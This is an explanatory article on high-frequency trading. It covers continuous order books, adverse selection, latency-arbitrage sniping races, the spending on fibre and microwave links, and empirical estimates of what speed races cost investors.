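# High-frequency trading strategies that exploit order types and continuous matching

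## How does a continuous order book decide who trades?

High-frequency trading is buying and selling by computer programs that place, change and cancel orders within millionths of a second and hold what they buy only briefly. It spread through stock and futures markets in the 2000s, as exchanges replaced their trading floors with electronic matching. Much of it is a faster version of an old business, in which traders stand ready to buy from anyone who wants to sell and to sell to anyone who wants to buy. Some of the profit comes from details of the exchanges' own rules, such as which of two equal orders trades first and who pays the fee. Regulators and economists have argued over those profits since at least 2010.

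An order book lists all unfilled buy and sell orders for one security on one exchange, sorted by price. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) repeats a 2009 estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use electronic books of this kind. The main alternative is a dealer market, in which designated firms set the prices.

### One stock, one book

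The table shows an example order book for one stock on one exchange. It lists each order's owner and number of shares, with the earliest order at each price on the left.

| Price | Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | Gus 1,000 |
| $10.02 | | Faye 300 |
| $10.01 | | Dev 200, Emma 400 |
| $10.00 | Ana 300, Ben 200 | |
| $9.99 | Carl 500 | |

The highest price any buyer offers, here $10.00, is the best buy price, or bid. The lowest price any seller will accept, here $10.01, is the best sell price, or ask. The gap between them, called the spread, is one cent. It cannot be narrower because one cent is the tick size, the smallest step by which quoted prices may differ for most US stocks.

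All seven orders are limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell at a stated price or better. Each stays in the book until it trades or its owner cancels it.

Hana now sends a limit order to buy 100 shares at $10.00. No seller will take that price, so the matching engine, the exchange's central computer, puts her order at the back of the line, behind Ana's 300 shares and Ben's 200.

Then Ivan sends a market order to sell 400 shares, which means he will accept the best prices available immediately. The engine starts with the highest buy price and, at that price, the earliest order. Ana buys 300 shares from him and Ben buys 100. Ben's other 100 shares are now first in line. Hana offered the same price but ordered later, so she gets nothing. This rule is called price-time priority because the best price trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest order trades first. Most exchanges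 use it, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015).

Ben cancels the rest of his order, which he can do at any time before it trades, so Hana is now first in line.

Next, Jo sends a limit order to buy 700 shares at up to $10.01. She gets Dev's 200 and Emma's 400 at $10.01, and the engine places an order for the remaining 100 in the book at that price, where it becomes the new best buy order. The best sell price is now Faye's $10.02. The spread is still one cent, but the best buy and sell prices have both risen by a cent. If Jo had been willing to pay $10.05, she would still have paid only $10.01 for the first 600 shares, because a trade happens at the price of the resting order. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates the same rule with a 2,000-share order for Microsoft stock.

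Finally, Kim sends a market order to buy 500 shares. Faye is offering only 300 at $10.02, so the engine fills the other 200 from Gus at $10.03. Kim pays an average of $10.024 per share. The best bid is now Jo's $10.01 and the best offer is Gus's $10.03, a spread of two cents. A new seller asking $10.02 would go ahead of Gus, however long Gus has waited, because time priority applies only between orders at the same price.

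Ivan and Kim paid to trade immediately. Hana instead placed a limit order, which may get a better price than a market order but is not guaranteed to trade. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) explains that how long an order waits depends on its place in line and on the orders that arrive after it. Many limit orders never trade because their owners cancel them or let them expire first. Exchanges also offer more elaborate order types, but the resulting traffic can always be broken down into limit and market orders.

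If Ben's cancellation had reached the exchange just before Ivan's order instead of after it, Ivan would have sold 300 shares to Ana and 100 to Hana, filling Hana's whole order. Under continuous matching, the engine processes messages one at a time as they arrive, so a gap of a millionth of a second between two messages has the same effect on the outcome as a gap of an hour.

### What a market maker earns and loses

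A market maker keeps buy and sell orders resting in the book and hopes to earn the spread between their prices. Suppose a firm has an order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and another to sell 100 at $10.01. If a trader who wants to sell immediately takes the first order and a trader who wants to buy immediately takes the second, the firm earns one dollar and is left with no shares.

Some traders in a hurry know something the market maker doesn't. One who has learned that the stock is about to rise will buy at $10.01, and the market maker will have sold too cheaply. The traders most eager to deal with the market maker are disproportionately the ones it would do better to avoid, a problem economists call adverse selection. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 that adverse selection alone is enough to produce a spread, even if market makers have no other costs and compete their profits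 down to zero.

A simple version of their argument fits the prices in the table, where the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices is $10.005. Suppose the stock's true value is equally likely to be ten cents above or ten cents below that, and one in twenty arriving traders knows which. The other nineteen buy or sell at random, for reasons unrelated to its value. The market maker gains an average of half a cent a share from each of them, which is the distance from the midpoint to its quoted price. The informed trader buys at $10.01 only when the stock is worth $10.105, so the market maker loses nine and a half cents a share. It loses the same amount when the informed trader sells. The nineteen gains of half a cent add up to nine and a half cents, so the market maker breaks even on average.

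Write μ for the fraction of traders who are informed, and V_high and V_low for the two possible values. The break-even spread is then

spread = μ × (V_high − V_low),

which here is 0.05 × $0.20, or one cent. Double the share of informed traders and the spread must double too. There is another way to see why $10.01 is the right selling price. The mere fact that somebody wants to buy is slight evidence that the value is high. It raises the odds from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, and the expected value of the stock, given those odds, is exactly $10.01.

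So uninformed traders pay for the losses that informed traders inflict on market makers, and anything that makes informed trading more common or more profitable widens the spread for everyone. A trader who reads a public price a moment before the market maker does also counts as informed, even with no secret information.

### Who makes markets now

On the old trading floors, this work belonged largely to specialists, who had advantages of time and place on the floor in exchange for obligations about how they traded. By 2010, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*, the work had largely passed to firms trading with their own money, which had none of the specialists' formal privileges or duties.

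The SEC called many of these firms high-frequency traders, though it acknowledged that the term had no settled definition. It said people usually used the term for firms that generate and send orders with very fast programs, buy services that reduce delay, hold positions very briefly, cancel many orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day with almost no position. Ordinary market making can produce this many cancellations. A firm that quotes at several prices at once, and revises all of them whenever its estimate of the stock's value changes, may cancel 90 percent or more of its orders, often within a second.

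These firms mostly own or rent a shorter path to the matching engine. Exchanges sell direct data feeds and co-location, which is space for a customer's machines close to the exchange's own. US rules require exchanges to send their best prices to a central processor, which combines them into one public stream, and forbid them to send the same data to private customers any earlier. But combining the prices takes time, and a direct feed skips that step. In 2010 the processors needed around five or six thousandths of a second to handle price quotations, while the fastest traders already measured time in millionths of a second. Between exchanges, firms use the fastest fibre and microwave links they can get. Trading programs now operate in billionths of a second, according to Verhulst's doctoral thesis on futures markets, *Market manipulation in a high-frequency context* (2024).

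There is no precise figure for high-frequency traders' share of the market. In 2010 the SEC reported that estimates varied widely and were typically half of US share volume or more. The European regulator ESMA studied 100 stocks in May 2013 and found a share of 24 to 43 percent of the value traded, depending on the method of counting, according to the law firm CMS's note *ESMA* (2014). For the United States in 2025, O'Connor (2025), in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, gives close to 45 percent. O'Connor works for a broker, Liquidnet, and the figure includes all other non-bank market makers as well as trading away from exchanges, so it is a poor measure of high-frequency firms' share of any one order book. Somewhat under half of US volume, loosely defined, is about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows.

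### Many books, one national price

In 1975 Congress told the SEC to help build a "national market system" out of exchanges that then traded by hand. Trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks became electronic fairly early, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept trading mostly on its floor until October 2006.

In 2001 US markets finished moving to prices in cents. The usual price step had been a sixteenth of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread fell from 6.25 cents to one cent. In 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent step for some stocks, but it has since postponed the start twice, as TradeInformer reported in *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule*. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules meant to make many competing exchanges behave in some respects like one market.

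That arrangement centres on the national best prices, which are the highest buy price and the lowest sell price displayed on any exchange. Suppose a second exchange also trades the stock in the table, with a best buy price of $10.00 and a best sell price of $10.02. The national best prices are $10.00 and $10.01. If Kim's order to buy arrives at the second exchange, that exchange may not simply fill it at $10.02 while the first one displays $10.01, but has to send the order on or return it. Rule 611 of the regulation, the trade-through rule, imposes this duty. A companion provision requires exchanges to keep their members from displaying a buy price that equals or exceeds another exchange's sell price.

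The linkage covers price, but the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) states that the rule creates no time priority between exchanges. Hana was behind 500 shares at $10.00 on the first exchange, but on the second she might have been first in line at the same price and traded before Ana. Each exchange therefore has its own line for a stock at each price, and a trader can choose one or join several.

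Trading in NYSE-listed stocks changed quickly after 2005. According to SEC figures published in 2010, the NYSE's share of that trading fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009. The exchange's average time to fill a small order that could trade at once fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Across all venues, the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268, while the number of trades a day rose more than sevenfold. Regulation NMS was only one of the causes, and the SEC presented the figures without judging whether investors were better off.

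Eight exchanges traded these stocks in 2005, and 17 did by June 2026. Cboe's *U.S. Equities Market Volume Summary* listed 18 that August, after the Texas Stock Exchange had opened, and showed about half of all volume trading off the exchanges, with dealers and private venues. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing both the trade-through rule and the companion provision. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that changes to the regulation could come in early 2027.

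### What counts as an exploit

The SEC's 2010 release describes a trick that a fast firm could play with the national best price. Suppose the national best bid for a thinly traded stock is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.05, and a dealer guarantees to fill orders of up to 1,000 shares at the national best price. A trader places an order on an exchange to sell 100 shares at $10.01. That becomes the national best offer, so the dealer must sell her 1,000 shares at $10.01 instead of $10.05. She saves $40 and cancels the small order. All the systems work as designed, but the dealer had assumed that the national best price would come from people who wanted to trade at it.

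From here on, "exploit" means a profitable use of a rule that the rule's makers did not intend, whether a person or a program discovered it. Ordinary market making is not an exploit, because the SEC wanted Regulation NMS to encourage traders to display limit orders, as market makers do.

The term does not imply that a strategy is legal or illegal. Traders may lawfully race to trade against out-of-date prices or to be first in line at a new price. Spoofing is illegal. It means placing orders to mislead others, with the intent to cancel them before they trade. The trader in the example is spoofing if she never meant her small order to trade. Other strategies depend on order types that the exchanges designed and offered to customers.

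Those last cases are hard to fit to the definition because a rule can have more than one maker. US exchanges must file their rule changes with the SEC for approval. When an exchange builds an order type that helps its customers get around an SEC rule, the exchange plainly intended that result, but the SEC may not have. The SEC's intention is the one that counts, because it made the rule the customers are getting around.

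## Why can the fastest trader profit from news that everyone can see?

Traders can often estimate what one security is worth from the price of another. The clearest example is the E-mini and SPY, which both follow the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the index, and it trades at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SPY is a fund whose shares trade at about a tenth of the index on stock exchanges with matching engines in New Jersey. Prices usually move in Chicago first. Anyone who pays for a data feed can see the move, but a trader can still profit from it in New Jersey.

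### Six messages, one winner

Suppose SPY's best buy price is $112.00, its best sell price is $112.01, and a market maker has 1,000 shares for sale at $112.01. A burst of buying in Chicago then lifts the E-mini by one index point, which is worth ten cents on a share of SPY. SPY's midpoint should now be $112.105, but the market maker's order is still in the book at $112.01, a price that is now out of date, or stale.

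The market maker's program reads the new futures price and sends a message to cancel the order. Five other firms read the same price at the same moment, over equally fast links, and each sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at $112.01, with an instruction to cancel any part that cannot trade immediately. All six messages reach New Jersey within a few millionths of a second of each other.

Continuous matching processes orders and cancellations one at a time. If the cancellation is first, the five buy orders have nothing to trade with. If a buy order is first, its owner buys 1,000 shares for 9.5 cents less than each is worth, a gain of $95, and can lock in most of it by selling futures at the same time. The other four buy orders and the cancellation fail.

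The fastest trader can profit by sniping, which means trading against a resting order with an out-of-date price before its owner can cancel it. A market maker can be sniped even when it is as fast as its rivals. When it races five equally fast rivals, its cancellation arrives first one time in six, because its one message competes with five of theirs. With N firms in the race, it arrives first one time in N.

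In Glosten and Milgrom's argument, market makers lose to people who know something they don't. Here all six firms learn the same thing at the same instant, but one still profits at the market maker's expense because the exchange has to process one message first.

### The future and the fund

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) looked for these opportunities in the exchanges' own records of the E-mini and SPY from 2005 to 2011, which are time-stamped to the millisecond.

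They first measured how closely the two prices move together. The prices move together almost perfectly over a day, an hour or a minute, but much less closely over shorter intervals. On a scale where 1 means the prices move in step and 0 means their movements are unrelated, the median correlation in 2011 was about 0.1 for price changes over ten milliseconds and below 0.01 for changes over one millisecond.

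Distance accounts for some of this, since light needs about four milliseconds to get from Chicago to New York. But the correlation was still near zero at four milliseconds, whether the three economists used Chicago time, New York time or each exchange's own clock. They found the same breakdown between the stocks of similar companies, such as Home Depot and Lowe's. A price in one order book changes only when a trader's message arrives there.

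A trader can profit while the second price lags. On the afternoon of 9 August 2011, the E-mini jumped about two and a half index points, equal to 25 cents on a SPY share, and for an instant SPY's price didn't react. A trader who bought SPY and sold the future in that instant made an almost riskless profit. In an earlier draft, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) counted about a thousand such opportunities a day in this pair and valued them at about $75 million a year.

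The median opening lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only seven in 2011. The median profit per opening stayed at about 0.08 index points, which is $4 on a futures contract or 0.8 cents on a SPY share. The number of openings rose and fell with the market's volatility. Traders had to be about fourteen times faster to collect the same amount, which suggests that competition was not reducing the profit per opening.

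A separate study supports the rough size of the SPY prize. In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) matched futures trades to SPY trades on 558 days between April 2010 and August 2012. SPY's trading rate rose about thirtyfold whenever the E-mini's price changed. They attributed 15 percent of all SPY trades, or 20 billion shares, to these reactions and estimated the profit at about $0.5 billion, a little over $200 million a year.

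That is nearly three times the other estimate. Both imply about nine billion shares a year, so almost all of the difference comes from the assumed profit per share. Laughlin and his co-authors assumed 2.5 cents, the full value of the smallest possible move in the futures price, without subtracting the cost of entering and exiting the trade. The lower estimate is therefore probably more accurate.

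*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) lists dozens of pairs besides SPY and the E-mini, including Treasury bonds and their futures, gold futures and gold funds, and crude oil contracts in New York and London. Even SPY's price on one exchange can lag its price on another. Federal Reserve announcements set off the same kind of race. The 2013 draft roughly estimated the total from these races at billions of dollars a year. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), a later study of London exchange data, estimated about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets alone.

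Economists can also look for openings without pairing securities. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) follows Budish and his colleagues in comparing each stock's new midpoint with its previous best prices. An upward opening occurs when the midpoint lands more than a cent above the old best sell price, so anyone still selling at the old price is selling too cheaply.

Public records are much less useful for showing the race itself because they omit messages that arrived too late. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of CME's public data feed, found separate transactions only microseconds (millionths of a second) apart. Races are the leading explanation, but firms might also be reacting to the previous transaction, or the exchange's order-entry system might be releasing messages in bunches. The public feed doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation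 is right.

### What sniping does to the spread

To work out how much the race costs investors who aren't in it, Budish, Cramton and Shim built a model that makes market making as easy as possible. A public signal gives the exact value of a security at every moment. Investors arrive at random to buy or sell one share, and they have no private information. Trading firms can hold shares at no cost and can always close their positions at the true value. Because market makers face no informed traders, they should undercut one another until the spread is zero.

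Sniping stops that from happening. Let s be the spread, so that each investor pays s/2 more than a share is worth when buying, or receives s/2 less when selling. Investors arrive a times a minute. The value jumps b times a minute, up or down, by an amount J that is larger than s/2. Of N equally fast firms, one keeps a single share resting on each side of the book, and the others wait to snipe.

When the value jumps, the stale order is mispriced by J − s/2. The quoting firm loses that amount unless its cancellation comes first, so its average profit per minute is

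a·s/2 − b·((N − 1)/N)·(J − s/2).

Each sniper wins one race in N, so its average profit per minute is

b·(1/N)·(J − s/2).

A sniper is free to start quoting, and the quoting firm is free to stop and snipe instead. Neither wants to switch only if the two profits are equal. Set them equal and move the quoting firm's loss to the other side, where (N − 1)/N and 1/N add up to one:

a·s/2 = b·(J − s/2), which gives s = 2bJ/(a + b).

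The left side of the first equation is what investors pay, and the right side is what stale orders are worth to whoever wins the race. The number of firms no longer appears in the equation.

Suppose five investors arrive each minute and the asset's value jumps by three cents once a minute. The spread is then 2 × 1 × 3 ÷ 6, or one cent. Each investor pays half a cent, for a total of 2.5 cents a minute. Trading against a stale order earns three cents less half a cent, which is also 2.5 cents.

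With six firms, the quoting firm takes in 2.5 cents a minute from the spread for each share it quotes. It loses five races in six, which costs it about 2.08 cents a minute on average, so it keeps about 0.42 cents. Each of the five snipers wins one race in six and also makes about 0.42 cents a minute. Together the six firms make 2.5 cents a minute, all of it from investors, who cover the quoting firm's losses to snipers when they pay the spread.

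Competition can't push the spread below one cent. A firm that quoted a spread of 0.8 cents would collect 2 cents a minute from investors and lose about 2.17 to snipers, so it would do better by sniping. At a spread of 1.2 cents, quoting would earn one cent a minute against 0.4 for sniping, so snipers would start quoting narrower spreads.

The formula has the same form as Glosten and Milgrom's, in which the spread is the share of informed traders times the gap between the high and low values. Here one arrival in six is a jump and the high and low values are six cents apart, so the spread is one cent. A jump in public information causes the same kind of loss for a market maker as an informed trader would, although nobody has any private information.

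Real jumps vary in size, and sniping is profitable only when the jump is larger than s/2. The full model therefore replaces J − s/2 with its average over jumps larger than s/2, multiplied by the probability that a jump is that large.

Sniping also makes larger trades more expensive. Suppose the market maker quotes a second share on each side, but only one investor in five wants two. Snipers take the second share every time they win, but it earns revenue from only one investor a minute. Putting a = 1 into the formula gives a spread of three cents on that share, three times the spread on the first. Market makers display fewer shares when they expect snipers to take every stale one.

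Budish and colleagues claim that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than before electronic trading. Real market makers have other costs, and no real signal is perfect, so sniping adds to a spread that would exist anyway. In heavily traded stocks, the one-cent tick may hide this effect, because a spread already at one cent can't narrow if sniping stops. Sniping would instead reduce the number of shares on offer.

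### Why entry and faster machines do not help

In most businesses, high profits attract new firms, which cut prices until the profits are gone. Here new firms only divide the same total profit into smaller shares. With ten firms in the example instead of six, each earns 0.25 cents a minute, the market maker loses nine races in ten, and investors still pay 2.5 cents.

Firms stop entering when the cost of being fast uses up what each of them earns. If speed costs each of N firms c a minute, this happens when N·c = a·s/2, the amount investors pay a minute. At a cost of 0.25 cents a minute per firm, ten firms enter and spend everything investors pay on cables, machines and programmers. In the model, the prize therefore equals both the total spending on speed and the cost to investors.

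Faster equipment doesn't reduce the available profit either. If every firm halves its reaction time, each still wins one race in N, and the price jumps are still three cents. The trading opportunities just disappear sooner, as they did between 2005 and 2011.

Each firm has a reason to buy a faster link, even though all of them would make more if none did. Suppose the link costs 0.4 cents a minute in the earlier example of six firms and a one-cent spread. If nobody buys it, each firm keeps its 0.42 cents. If one firm buys it alone, that firm wins every race and can make about 2.1 cents after paying for the link. If all six buy it, they are equally fast again and each keeps only 0.02 cents, but a firm that refuses while the other five buy never wins a race and makes nothing. Buying is therefore the better choice whatever the others do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a recent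 survey, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), still describes the speed race that way.

Budish and his colleagues conclude that only a different way of processing orders would remove the profit from being fastest. They propose collecting orders for a short interval and filling them together in an auction.

### Cables and towers

The race is best documented on the route between Chicago and New Jersey. Laughlin and his co-authors estimated how long a price took to travel one way from the futures market to Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret.

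| Period | Fastest link | One-way time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2010 | Existing optical fibre | 7.25 to 7.95 |
| From August 2010 | Spread Networks' fibre | 6.65 |
| By September 2012 | Licensed microwave networks | 4.2 to 5.2 (estimated) |
| Physical limit | Light in a straight line | 3.93 |

Spread Networks spent an estimated $300 million on a cable that ran nearly straight, while older cables followed railways and went around mountains. One industry observer said at the time that anybody trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead." The advantage was short-lived, as a microwave network between the two cities had all its licences by that autumn and may have been running by early 2011.

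Microwave networks are faster than fibre-optic cables because light travels only about two-thirds as fast through glass as through air, and because a chain of radio towers can follow a straighter line than a cable can. The Earth's curvature limits each hop to about 70 kilometres, so a network needs at least 20 or so hops. Laughlin and his co-authors found 15 networks in the licensing records of the Federal Communications Commission, several registered to obscure companies such as Thought Transmissions. The faster networks were generally cheaper, because each extra tower adds both delay and cost. At $250,000 a hop, the networks cost from about $4.5 million to $20 million.

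Trading records show the effect of the new links. In the spring of 2010, the first SPY reactions came seven or eight milliseconds after a futures trade, and by August 2012 they came after three or four. From early 2012, some reactions arrived before light could have made the trip. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that programs in New Jersey may have been predicting the next futures trade, or that firms may have been sending orders to both places at prearranged times.

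They put the total cost at more than $500 million, counting the Spread cable and five years of building and running the microwave networks. That is close to their estimate of the SPY profits, and the model predicts that spending will rise to match the available profits. But the match is weak evidence for the model, because both totals are rough and the same links also served traders in many other securities.

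Later records show that firms kept pursuing smaller and smaller gains. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird’s Eye View of the World’s Fastest Networks*, used the licences to reconstruct each network on the slightly longer route to a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey. The fastest path took 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 and 3.962 in 2020, compared with 3.955 for light travelling in a straight line. By changing towers, firms had saved 38 microseconds in seven years and had only seven microseconds left to gain. Nine networks were connected in April 2020, and the fastest two were 0.4 microseconds apart. These times are calculated from path lengths and exclude the delay at each tower, which could change the ranking.

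Some networks dropped out. National Tower Company got its licences in 2013, spent two years shortening its path, and cancelled 71 licences in 2017 and 2018. Webline Holdings was still operating in 2020, although its path to Secaucus was ten microseconds slower than the best. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suspect that traders valued its reliability. It had more alternative routes than the leader, so it may have been faster when bad weather broke its rivals' links.

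No link can beat light, so the race on this route is nearly over, but firms have kept spending elsewhere. Budish estimated in 2023 that the whole speed race cost something like $10 billion a year or more, and thought that skilled people might be the most important expense. In October 2026, *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that CME had measured faster round trips in tests of its trading platform in the cloud. A month later, the network company Avelacom opened a fast route between the Australian exchange ASX in Sydney and CME in Chicago for firms that trade in both markets, according to *Avelacom launches low-latency route linking ASX and CME data centres* (Srinivasan, 2026).

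## How much do speed races cost, and who pays?

The estimates for SPY and the E-mini cover one pair of securities. Researchers can't extend them to a whole market by adding up every pair, because nobody has a full list of the signals that set off races. Aquilina and colleagues avoided that problem by searching the London Stock Exchange's records for races, whatever had started them.

### Finding the losers

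An exchange's public data feed reports only changes to the order book. In the six-firm race for SPY, it would show one trade of 1,000 shares but not the five failed messages, so the race would look like an ordinary purchase. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) points out that even the most detailed data researchers can usually get has this gap.

The exchange does keep a record, because it sends every loser a message saying that the order has expired or that the cancellation was too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain these messages for the stocks in the FTSE 350 index. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock recorded when each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, after which its sender could do nothing to speed it up.

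Aquilina and colleagues counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book. Two trading desks at one firm could count as two participants.
- At least one of them was trying to trade. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
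- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

For the last condition, they added the time the exchange took to process and report the first message, typically 150 microseconds, to the 29 microseconds the fastest firms needed to respond. The resulting window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, which holds London's hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four a day. The next 250 stocks averaged 70 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but the exchange's machines passed it along more slowly. Races took up 0.043 seconds of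 a FTSE 100 stock's trading day and accounted for 22 percent of the value traded.

### Who wins, and from whom

Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for more than 80 percent of the race losses. That fits the sniping model, in which equally fast firms take turns winning.

In the model, however, market makers are as fast as snipers, while most of London's were slower. Orders to trade won about 90 percent of races, and cancellations won only 10 percent. Four of the six leading firms did 57 percent of the buying and selling against resting orders in races but owned only 11 percent of the orders that were hit. Participants outside the top six owned 58 percent of them. They tried to cancel in fewer than 8 percent of the races that involved their orders, compared with 35 percent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower firm hears that its order has traded before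 it works out that its price is stale.

Being fast did little to protect firms with resting orders. Ten seconds after a race, the market had moved against the resting order's owner by an average of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of one percent) if the owner was a top-six firm and 1.9 if it wasn't. Outside races, resting orders earned 0.35 basis points for top-six firms and 0.15 for others. Owners of resting orders therefore recover some of their race losses through the spread paid by everyone else who trades with them.

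Some of the owners may be investors themselves. In about 12 percent of races, someone had posted a better price in the previous 100 microseconds, as one would expect if a fund's trading program offered an attractive price and fast firms rushed to take it.

### From half a tick to five billion dollars

The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick per share, or just under £2 in total, measured against the midpoint ten seconds later. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money after one second. Sniping therefore carries some risk, but much less than ordinary high-frequency trading. The head of Virtu, one of the largest firms, has said that 51 or 52 percent of its trades make money.

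Race profits in the 350 stocks were about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points of the total value traded. Spread over only the trading outside races, the cost is 0.53 basis points. At that rate, a saver who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53 pence, and a fund that trades £10 billion a year pays about £530,000.

The estimate that ending races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent comes from these numbers and the model. Outside races, traders paid an average of about 3.2 basis points above the midpoint when buying, or received that much less when selling. Market makers need this income to cover their losses to snipers and to traders with private information. If sniping stopped, competition would push the spread down until it covered only the losses to traders with private information. The percentage saved is then race profits divided by what traders pay outside races, or 0.53 basis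 points divided by 3.2, which is about 17 percent.

Aquilina and colleagues also report that price movement after races accounts for a third of the spread. This overstates what investors would save if races ended, because it includes the half-spread that the sniper pays to trade.

The 17 percent estimate assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving and that the tick size would let them quote narrower prices. Nobody has stopped the races in London and measured what happens to the spread.

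The answer also depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Longest gap allowed | Races a day per FTSE 100 stock | Share of value traded in races | Race profits, as a share of all trading (basis points) | Implied cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method (about 200, at most 500) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
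| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

All columns except the second cover the full 350 stocks. A three-millisecond window captures races between firms of unequal speed, but it also gives the second firm time to react to something new. No window captures a firm that sends nothing because it sees it is too late. The main method is a sensible middle choice, but the range from 7 to 42 percent better reflects the uncertainty in the study's results.

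The worldwide figure is extrapolated from London data. Daily race profits there rose almost in proportion to trading volume, which alone explained 81 percent of their variation. Aquilina and colleagues therefore multiplied 0.42 basis points by a year's trading volume. This gives about £60 million for the UK. For all exchanges that reported to the World Federation of Exchanges, it gives $4.8 billion in 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion from the narrowest and widest windows. For 2020, when trading was unusually heavy, the estimate is $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

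This estimate assumes that every stock market loses to races at London's 2015 rate. About $2.8 billion of the 2018 total comes from three US exchange groups, and the US rate is probably different. Each US stock trades on many exchanges, so a price change on one can start a race on all the others, which would make the true figure higher. Some exchanges included their opening and closing auctions in the volumes they reported, which makes the estimate too high. The total also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options. It is therefore only a rough estimate, in the billions of dollars a year.

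### What automated market making saved

Investors also gained from the arrival of fast trading programs, and the best early evidence comes from a change at the NYSE. Until 2003, specialists there published the best prices by hand. The exchange then began publishing a new price automatically whenever its order book changed, starting with some stocks and adding others over several months. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the staggered start to separate the effect of automation from other changes. Trading programs got quicker feedback and sent more messages.

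In large stocks the spread narrowed, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders, probably because a program can watch the market and reprice an old order more easily than a person can. Small stocks showed no significant effect, though the test was weaker there. Market makers' own revenue rose, although the three economists had expected competition to reduce it. They suggested that few firms had good programs at first, so investors received only part of the saving. In the version published in 2011, Hendershott and colleagues again found narrower spreads in large stocks. They also found that less of the adjustment in prices came through trades, because quotes reflected news before anyone traded on it.

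These findings are consistent with the London results. The NYSE study compared programs with people, while the London study compared programs that race with the same programs in a market without races. Automation can cut a spread from ten basis points to three even if sniping accounts for half a basis point of what remains. According to the London study, electronic trading did make markets cheaper, but most of the fall in costs came before the late 2000s. Evidence from 2003 is therefore a poor argument for the later spending that cut reaction times from milliseconds to microseconds. The NYSE study also measured all electronic order traffic, including orders from the programs that pension funds use to split up large trades, so it doesn't isolate high-frequency traders.

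Both studies cover only trading costs. In International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026), the finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle argues that fast trading also affects how much companies pay to raise money and how much they invest, though not uniformly.

### Slow feeds are a smaller problem

Much of the public argument about high-frequency trading has been about a different kind of profit, which comes from seeing prices on an exchange's direct feed before they appear in the public stream. Dark pools, private venues that don't display their orders, often fill trades at the midpoint of the best national buy and sell prices. Suppose those are $161.11 and $161.15, so an investor's buy order waiting in the pool would fill at $161.13. If the best sell price then drops to $161.12, a trader who sees the drop before the pool updates its prices can sell to the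 investor at $161.13 and buy the shares back at $161.12.

Bartlett and McCrary (2019), in *How rigged are stock markets?*, measured how much a trader could make from stale prices in the public data stream for the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index over eleven months in 2015 and 2016. The stream ran 1.1 milliseconds behind the exchanges, but its prices were still correct for 97 percent of the shares traded at them. A trader who exploited every stale price would have made $14.4 million before costs on $3.7 trillion of trading, or 0.04 basis points, about a tenth of the London figure. For the whole US market, Bartlett and McCrary put the limit at around $300 million a year.

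One of Bartlett and McCrary's comparisons is wrong, however. They set the $14.4 million against the $37 billion they say market makers could have earned from a one-cent spread on the same trades. That spread would yield $37 billion only if every share cost a dollar. At $50 to $100 a share, it would yield $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion. The profit from stale prices was therefore 2 to 4 percent of the spread, which is still small but well above the 0.04 percent their figures imply.

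Bartlett and McCrary warn against concluding from this that latency arbitrage hardly matters. They measured the delay in one data stream, and the SPY races would happen even if every trader had the fastest feed. London has no official national best price, as *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) notes, and its races take place at a single matching engine. The same paper reports that the US public stream has become faster since 2016, which should have further reduced the profit from its delay.

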